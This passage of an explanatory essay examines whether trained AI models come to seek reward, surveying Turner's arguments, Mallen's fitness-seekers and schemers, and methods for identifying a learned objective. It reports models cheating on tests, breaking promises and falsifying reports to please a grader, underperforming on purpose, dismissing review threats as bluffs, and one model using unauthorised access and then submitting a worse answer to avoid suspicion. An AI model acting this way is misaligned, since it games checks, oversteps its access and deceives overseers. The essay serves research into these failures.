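So the restriction to model-free methods doesn't protect Turner's conclusion as well as it seems to. But the network follows its *record* of rewards, so if someone fed it a false record of wins on the left, it would presumably stay on the left, much as the thermostat kept controlling the temperature at its sensor with a candle beside it.

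### What cheating shows

Language models often find unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and many people took it to refute Turner.

Turner replied that the term covers two different things. In *specification gaming*, the model finds an unintended solution that scores well. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to increase the reward for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the code that calculates it. Turner thinks that almost everything seen so far is specification gaming. He cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead a model by stages towards editing its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He adds that a model's stated reasoning doesn't show which of the two it is doing. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should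 do X" may loosely mean "to do well", may be imitating stories about AI, or may be seeking reward, either as a step towards some other aim or as a final aim.

Turner is right that cheating by itself doesn't show that a model values reward, since training can strengthen a habit of copying out test answers as it strengthened the habit of moving right in CoinRun. But requiring a model to edit the reward function is stricter than his own definition. A model that reliably gave up the task to satisfy whatever was scoring it would be a reward optimizer in the 2022 sense, even if it never touched the reward code. Turner has since predicted that standard reinforcement learning won't produce a model that both chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tries to influence the reward signal itself. Evidence that a model does only the first could therefore count against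 his 2022 essay without contradicting the prediction.

Turner has also given up an argument that assumed reward-seeking would need to start early in training, before an agent knew anything about reward. Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so the training can strengthen thoughts about it. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

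### Aims that training cannot weed out

Moving the coin or the cheese during training can remove a wrong goal only if pursuing that goal then earns the agent less reward. An agent that competently sought reward would go wherever the coin was and lose nothing, so even moving the coin in every level would not remove that aim.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by Alex Mallen, extends this argument from reward to anything close to being selected. It builds on Mallen's behavioural selection model, a way of working out which patterns of thought in a network would act during training in ways that cause their own survival. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives three main answers. "Fitness-seekers" want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to it, such as reward. "Schemers" want to be selected because it will give them power to use for some further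 end. "Kludges" are collections of narrower aims, such as flattering users and copying out test answers, that happen to add up to a high score. All three behave identically in training when they perform at their best.

Faulty rewards favour all of them over honest work. Suppose that 5% of training tasks have broken tests that only a cheat can pass. A model that always does the task honestly averages 0.95, while a model that does whatever scores best averages 1. Under the natural gradient with a step size of 1, the odds in favour of the cheat grow by a factor of exp(0.05) at each step, and it goes from a probability of 1% to one half in

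ln 99 / 0.05 ≈ 92 steps.

But a kludge with a separate habit of cheating on broken tests also gets an average score of 1, so Mallen needs a reason other than the score to favour fitness-seekers over kludges. He suggests that training strengthens a simple aim on every task if the aim applies to every task, but strengthens a habit only where it is useful. In 2022, Turner had allowed that varied training might have this effect. Mallen also thinks that a schemer's extra reasoning, "seek reward only while it helps my real plan", might fade because it is never needed in training. Both suggestions are plausible but little more than guesses about how networks learn, and Mallen himself writes that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise.

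Developers could try to tell these aims apart with what Mallen calls an honest test. They would offer the AI complete control over its own weights and training inside a sealed computer. The AI could set its reward to the maximum, but the developers would then probably decide not to use that AI.

- An AI that wants reward on the current episode (the set of actions that share a reward) should accept, because it doesn't care what happens to it afterwards.
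- An AI that wants influence in deployment, meaning that it wants to be the one doing the work once developers put a model to use, should refuse and give up the reward.
- A schemer should refuse too, and go on behaving well until it has a real chance of power.
- A kludge has no settled answer, since none of its habits was formed for such an offer.
- An AI that only wanted the task done would have no use for the offer.

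A refusal therefore wouldn't show that the AI was safe. A reward-seeker might also refuse because it didn't believe the offer. Acceptance would be more informative, but Mallen worries that developers who train an AI not to accept such offers will end up with one that has learned to distrust honest tests, or one that wants influence.

He describes a further kind that looks only at the *return* on each action, which is the sum of the rewards that come after it, with later ones discounted:

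Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

If an episode has three actions and one reward of 10 at the end, and the discount factor γ is 1, every action has a return of 10. An AI that wants return then behaves like one that wants reward on the episode. If the rewards are 2, 3 and 5 after successive actions, the returns are 10, 8 and 5. An AI that cared about the total might use its last action to stop someone from cancelling the first reward, but one that cared only about the return on that action would have no reason to. Mallen thinks the second kind of AI might be safer, since it is nearly impossible to seize power in one action, though he doesn't put much trust in it having difficulty coordinating across actions.

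It is less clear how any of these types would behave in use, when nobody is scoring it. A reward-seeker might act as if it were always in training, however strong the evidence against it. Or its other motives, good or bad, might take over once it believed it would not be scored. Mallen regards all the types as idealised and expects real systems to be mixtures of them. He also concedes that the selection model leaves out how AI systems might revise their aims by reflecting on them, which he thinks could be the dominant influence.

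*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that view, training might make a model seek reward by bringing out a character who cares about scores. Turner similarly suspects that models may pick up the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward.

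### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports the most direct experiment so far. The experiment measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. The idea resembles outcome devaluation in rats, in which experimenters make food pellets unpleasant, but it is closer to moving the pellets to a different lever.

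The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because models often suspect a test. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both sets had to include users who disagreed with the grader because, in earlier trials, models that learned what one party wanted tended to assume that the others wanted it too.

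The score is the difference between the two copies in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants it) − logit(rate when the rival wants it)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means that the grader's wishes count for more than the rival's.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that particular model, which was trained from one that already favoured the grader. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that a change in the gap is more trustworthy than the gap's size.

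They then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks with exploitable tests. Both models had learned to edit the test files, a trick the documents never mentioned. In the model built from gpt-oss-120b, the grader's preference shifted the use of comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. In the model built from Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. So rewarding the models for a specific kind of cheating made them more responsive to a grader's preference about something unrelated, which is hard to explain if they had learned only to edit test files.

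EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to cheat on these problems very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased cheating, on average across models, in all but one of its evaluations, though this change in behaviour doesn't show that the models' aims changed.

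### The broken promise

Højmark and colleagues also applied their method to four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a training run meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the gap between the grader and each rival tended to grow during the run. The gaps among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed much less. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have widened every gap. The trend was clear on short programming tasks and mixed on some others.

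They then replaced programming style with honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete its task without the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that insists on honesty. The other set reversed the two. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
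|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

(The last column follows from the rates.) A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. The leadership's insistence on honesty hardly changed it either, but the same insistence from the grader reduced the rate to 9%. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either set of documents, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent.

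This is good evidence that the late checkpoint based its choices partly on what it thought the grader wanted. Breaking the promise also completes the task, though, so this isn't quite Turner's case of reward without the task. The evidence on o3 also comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. Even a perfect result would not show whether the model pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

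### Odd numbers

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* comes closer to Turner's case. The model's only task is to give a number. The instruction specifies one kind of number, but a stray field in the prompt suggests that the other kind earns the reward. A model that follows this hint fails the entire task.

The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than both the early checkpoint and the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. Renaming the field didn't stop it. Encoding the hint in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, didn't stop it either, and the model decoded the hint in its written reasoning. It sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. Telling it that people would review every such case did not reduce the rate to zero, and the model sometimes wrote that the threat must be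 a bluff.

By the 2022 definition, these are choices of reward over the task. They may not be consistent enough across different tasks to make the model a reward optimizer, and following a hint isn't tampering, so they don't contradict Turner's later prediction. The model may also have been guessing what an odd puzzle required. The instructions against using the hint make that less likely but still possible, because the model considered nearly every possible interpretation in its reasoning.

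Discussing these results, one commenter argued that only something close to a model seeking reward on the episode would misbehave so openly, since a schemer or an influence-seeker would have behaved well. Another replied that nobody could tell which kind of model it was, because training had not yet penalised it for looking misaligned, so a schemer had little reason to hide. The model also often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers really wanted it to take the hint.

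### Reasoning about graders

Models like o3 write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often it mentions scoring or oversight. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports such counts for the same training run. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run contained no alignment training. Broader reasoning about scoring and oversight increased on tests of ability too. In at least one test, it increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

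Successful cheating remained very rare throughout this part of the run, so frequent rewards for cheating can't easily explain the increase. Thinking about what a grader will check may simply help a model do well on honest tasks, as it helps students.

Safety training had uneven effects. In the test with falsified reports, reasoning about oversight and scoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible programming task, the reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would lead developers to hold the model back, the reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the large fall in reasoning in the first test means that the model behaves well for better reasons or has stopped writing down the old ones. A contributor to the online discussion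 of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* adds that the model often seems to convince itself that the developers wanted the bad action. A model that reasons like this is at least partly seeking their approval, even if it misjudges what they would approve of.

Anthropic has looked for signs of grader awareness in its models' internal states as well as in what they write. Højmark and colleagues report that the company's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, researchers found that the model's internal states differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and that the difference grew during training. When they suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's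 behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the network was using the representation. But a model whose goal is to do good work could also use a representation of how people will judge it.

In one case, Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This doesn't fit the simplest form of reward-seeking, since an AI that wanted only the highest immediate score would have submitted the perfect solution. Perhaps the model expected a penalty if someone noticed, in which case the worse solution would have had the higher expected reward. An AI that wanted to remain in use would have had the same reason to hide what it had done.

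Agents may also try to find out how their scoring works. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. An agent might want that information because it values the score, because it wants to pass for some other purpose, or because it can't otherwise tell what the task is. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking in closed models* describes a task that helps narrow down the reason. An agent that wants points can either cheat or give up some points for a legitimate hint, and the experimenters vary how many points it must give up. An agent that cheats only when it would lose many points by taking the hint is weighing the points against something, whereas one that cheats even when it would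 lose none has some other reason to cheat.

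## How a learned objective can be identified

The experiments on o3 tested a specific hypothesis, that the model cared about its grader. Without such a hypothesis, we can't identify a single reward that a system must want from its behaviour alone, because many different rewards make the same behaviour best.

### The cup in the kitchen

A robot starts in a hall. It can go straight to its dock, which ends the task and earns 5 points, or it can go to the kitchen, pick up a cup and carry it to the dock for 10. Going to the kitchen or waiting there earns nothing. Points lose a tenth of their value for each move of delay, so the discount factor γ is 0.9. The direct route is worth 5 and the kitchen route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the best plan is to fetch the cup.

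Now give each room a number, Φ, and add the following to the reward for moving from room s to room s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is 2 in the hall, 20 in the kitchen and 0 at the dock, the rewards change like this:

| Move | Old reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to dock | 5 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 18 − 2 = 16 | 16 |
| Wait in kitchen | 0 | 18 − 20 = −2 | −2 |
| Kitchen to dock | 10 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |

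The best plan under the new rewards is still to fetch the cup, although someone who saw only those rewards might think that the designer wanted the robot in the kitchen, since it gains 16 for going in and loses 10 for leaving. The kitchen route is now worth 16 + 0.9 × (−10) = 7 and the direct route is worth 3, each 2 less than before. Staying in the kitchen is worse than leaving, because the robot loses 20 points in total if it waits there forever and 10 if it leaves.

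The additions cancel out along the way. Entering the kitchen adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, and leaving subtracts 20 points one move later, which are also worth 18. Only the hall's 2 points remain, and every plan loses those. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that additions of this form never change the best policy, whatever Φ is, and that no other form guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment. Engineers use such additions, called reward shaping, to make learning easier. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that other bonuses may reward going round in circles. If the robot gained 16 points for entering the kitchen and lost nothing for leaving, it could walk in and out forever.

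Moving the coin in CoinRun separated two objectives that had looked the same, but rearranging the house would not separate these two rewards, because the additions cancel no matter which moves the house allows. The rewards rank every plan identically, so one could reasonably say that they express a single goal in two ways. Even so, someone who took the largest number in the training code for the robot's goal would be wrong.

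The two rewards do lead to different behaviour in a robot that looks only one move ahead. Under the old rewards, it takes the 5 points at the dock. Under the new ones, it goes to the kitchen for 16 points and stays there, because staying loses 2 points and leaving loses 10. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on how it plans as well as on its objective, and an observer sees only the combined result.

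### Bad planning or different goals

A robot that goes straight to the dock may want the cup there and plan badly, or it may plan well and not care about cups. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour. They point out that for any behaviour and any reward whatever, some planner connects the two. A robot that always fetches the cup might be any of these:

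- It wants the cup at the dock and plans well.
- It wants the cup kept away from the dock and always picks the worst available plan.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- It wants to make each of those moves for its own sake and never looks further ahead.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to narrow the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the reward and the planner. By that measure, the perverse robot is about as simple as the sensible one, because their descriptions differ only by two minus signs. The last two explanations are also short, since they consist of little more than a list of the robot's moves.

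They argue that the sensible explanation of human behavior is longer than the silly ones because it has to specify people's irrationality in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their case is argued rather than proved. It is weaker for a robot, whose sensible explanation could be quite short, though the problem of the minus signs remains.

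More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. They contrast this with earlier work by Amin and Singh on agents that plan perfectly, where watching the agent in enough different environments leaves only harmless ambiguities, such as whether the cup is worth 10 points or 100.

So an observer has to assume something about how the agent plans. People evidently do this with each other, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being foolish. Machine learning researchers commonly assume that agents make random mistakes but choose better options more often. This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic, because someone who keeps making the same error looks like someone who wants the result. The CoinRun researchers needed only the modest assumption that an agent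 able to get past monsters and lava was unlikely to be trying to reach the coin and failing. The theorem concerns only behaviour, but researchers can also examine how a machine plans.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock just big enough to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

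Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with a probability of 0.75 and slides the other way otherwise. Its chances of getting the cheese are

heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

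If the ice gets worse and the mouse goes the way it intends only a quarter of the time, heading left becomes the better way to reach the cheese on the right. A mouse that wants the cheese should then switch to heading left, once it has had a chance to discover the change, perhaps over many trials. If it does switch, it was heading right earlier because of where that took it.

The switch doesn't show whether the mouse wants the cheese or just wants to be on the right-hand square. To find out, the experimenter can make the cheese equally likely to turn up wherever the mouse goes, and then change the ice again. A mouse that wants only the cheese now has no reason to adjust, but one that wants to be on the right-hand square will keep adjusting.

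By this definition a finished thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still follows the same rule and drives the temperature further from its set point. A designer who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Likewise, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the finished network, whose weights no longer change.

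Powers would object that the thermostat copes with open windows and cold nights, which is all he requires of a purpose. The disagreement is about which changes a system has to cope with. Some networks, once trained, can also respond to a change in what their actions achieve, which the thermostat cannot. For example, the network with a memory that plays two slot machines changes its choice after the machines swap places, although its weights stay the same. One could call this a new policy or the old policy applied to a new history, but the network responds to the change in either case.

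An evolved organism can be an agent with respect to some outcomes but not others. A rat is an agent with respect to food if it can learn that its lever no longer produces food and stop pressing it. But no rat would lose its appetite because food had stopped helping rats to breed, so the individual rat is not an agent with respect to reproduction. Selection might well change rats' appetites over many generations, so rats and the process that produced them together look like an agent with respect to reproduction, just as the thermostat and its designer together look like an agent. People who deny that evolution has a goal needn't accept this. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method finds the right agents assumes that an agent responds to every change in the best way available, and selection often can't, as the sickle-cell gene shows.

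These answers depend on where the observer draws the boundary of the system, which is the main point of Samengo's *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017). For her, a system pursues a goal when many starting states lead to few end states. She imagines a demon who guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left. The gas ends up on the left however it started, so it appears to have the goal of shrinking. But the demon's memory records where the molecules were, so if the observer counts the demon as part of the system, different starting states lead to different end states and the goal disappears. Enlarging the system therefore removes a goal here, although including the designer gave the thermostat one. The answer still isn't arbitrary, because a researcher who decides to ask about a finished network has to find out how it responds.

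The result also depends on what the model includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model of the mouse omits the cheese, their method will label the mouse's position as its objective.

### A number for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They adopt Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour, and measure how much it helps. If an agent has a certain goal, they assume that it chooses each option with a probability proportional to

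exp(β × utility)

where β reflects how reliably the agent picks what serves the goal. They find the β that fits the behaviour best, and then compare the average log-probability of the agent's actual choices with what random guessing would give.

In their example the cheese is on the left or the right equally often, and the mouse heads towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting β predicts exactly that, so

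goal of getting cheese: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

random guessing: ln 0.5 = −0.69

score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

The same arithmetic can compare two possible goals. If a mouse always goes right and the cheese is on the right in 90% of trials, the goal of getting cheese scores 0.37 and the goal of being on the right scores 0.69. If the cheese were always on the right, both would score 0.69. The score measures how strongly the existing observations favour a goal, so the experimenter still has to move the cheese to tell the two goals apart.

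The minus signs are a problem here too. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 for cheese, because a negative β fits its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues were aware of this and suggest giving such cases a negative score.

In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff to reach a target area that was enlarged in stages. The best policy scored 37.8 for the true goal when the target was one square, 16.8 when it was three squares, and 18.9 when it was four. When a neural network instead searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so its behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching those squares better than it fitted the true goal. A researcher who accepted the best-fitting goal would have misidentified the agent's goal,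 even though the agent was doing its task perfectly.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect its target only through an intermediate step, it will score at least as high for the intermediate step as for the target. The score therefore can't separate means from ends, whereas Kenton and colleagues' test with the ice can. But their method may find an agent in one description of the mouse and none in an equivalent description, depending on which variables the researcher labels as "mechanisms".

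The score is difficult to apply to language models. Any system that behaves predictably gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be pointless. The researcher has to name an effect of the text, such as a grader's approval in the o3 experiments. The calculation also requires running many policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical outside small grids.

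### Reading and editing a network

In theory, researchers could avoid many of these problems by looking inside the network. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that someone who had worked out a network's algorithm might be able to tell which variables it pursues, and that the answer would hold in new situations. In 2024 they thought such methods were still at an early stage and that behavioural methods were more practical.

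The easiest test is whether the network's internal activity contains some piece of information, such as where the coin is. But a network can contain information that it doesn't act on, or that guides it without being its goal. For example, the CoinRun network assigned a high value to the end wall, but the agent didn't stop at the wall when it could run through it.

Editing is more informative, because it shows whether the information affects behaviour. But an edit can change behaviour without changing a goal. The heater's circuit holds two quantities, the dial setting and the sensor reading. Raising the sensor reading by 3 degrees, as the candle did, cools the room from 18.5 °C to 15.8 °C. Raising the dial by 3 degrees warms it to 21.2 °C. An engineer who didn't know which quantity was which would find that both strongly affect the room, though only the dial setting is the target. She could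 tell them apart by opening a window, because only the sensor reading would fall with the room's temperature.

That check works for a fixed target but not for one that moves. A network has to track a coin to chase it and a monster to avoid it, so the agent will take a different path if researchers edit the network's record of either location. They can learn more from where the agent goes. If it travels to the false location from several starting points, goes around obstacles and stops when it arrives, the edited quantity was probably its destination. If it only avoids that location, the quantity was a belief about a hazard. An edit with no effect is hard to interpret, because the network may store the same information elsewhere.

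The experiment that suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader similarly left it unclear whether the model was aiming at approval or using the grader as a guide to the task. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model represents the grader as wanting in a case where the grader's wishes conflict with the task.

### One robot with three possible objectives

Engineers have trained a household robot to put cups in the dishwasher. In training, every cup was in the kitchen, and a camera above the dishwasher awarded a point for each cup that went in. The robot may want to put cups in the dishwasher, to make trips from the kitchen to the dishwasher, or to get points from the camera. Any of these goals would have earned full marks, so the training record can't show which one the robot has. The record is evidence against some other goals, such as staying in the bedroom.

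As in the test for the controlled variable, the engineers have to supply the candidates themselves. They then need a situation in which each pair leads to different behaviour:

| Pair | Intervention | What each objective predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cups or trips | Put the only cup in the bedroom | Cups: goes to the bedroom. Trips: goes to the kitchen |
| Cups or points | Leave a cup in the kitchen, and a photograph of a cup that also earns a point beside the camera | Cups: fetches the cup. Points: holds up the photograph |
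| Trips or points | Turn off the camera | Trips: carries on as before. Points: stops |

The robot has to know that the photograph earns a point and that the camera is off. If the engineers teach it this by further training, they may change the objective they are trying to discover, since a robot that pursued cups might start to pursue points. They could instead explain these facts to a robot that understands language, or let one with a memory try the photograph while its weights stay fixed.

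They also have to rule out ignorance. A robot that failed to notice the cup in the bedroom would go to the kitchen, just like one whose goal was trips there. Reading information from the network helps here, because ignorance is a less likely explanation if the robot's internal activity registers the cup in the bedroom and it heads for the kitchen anyway. Blocking its usual route would then test whether it is trying to reach the kitchen. If it finds another way round, it probably is. If it keeps driving into the obstacle, the trips may be a fixed habit rather than a goal.

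One arrangement separates all three objectives at once, with the only cup in the bedroom and the photograph beside the camera. Assume that the robot does what its objective recommends 80% of the time and makes each of the other two choices 10% of the time. In five trials it goes to the bedroom four times and the kitchen once. The probability of that sequence is

cups: 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096

trips: 0.1⁴ × 0.8 = 0.00008

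points: 0.1⁴ × 0.1 = 0.00001

The result favours cups over trips by 512 to 1, and cups over points by 4,096 to 1. But the 80% is an assumption about how well the robot plans, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that no number of trials could establish it. The calculation also assumes that the robot treats the trials as ordinary work. A robot that recognised them as tests, and wanted to pass so that its owners would keep it, would also go to the bedroom.
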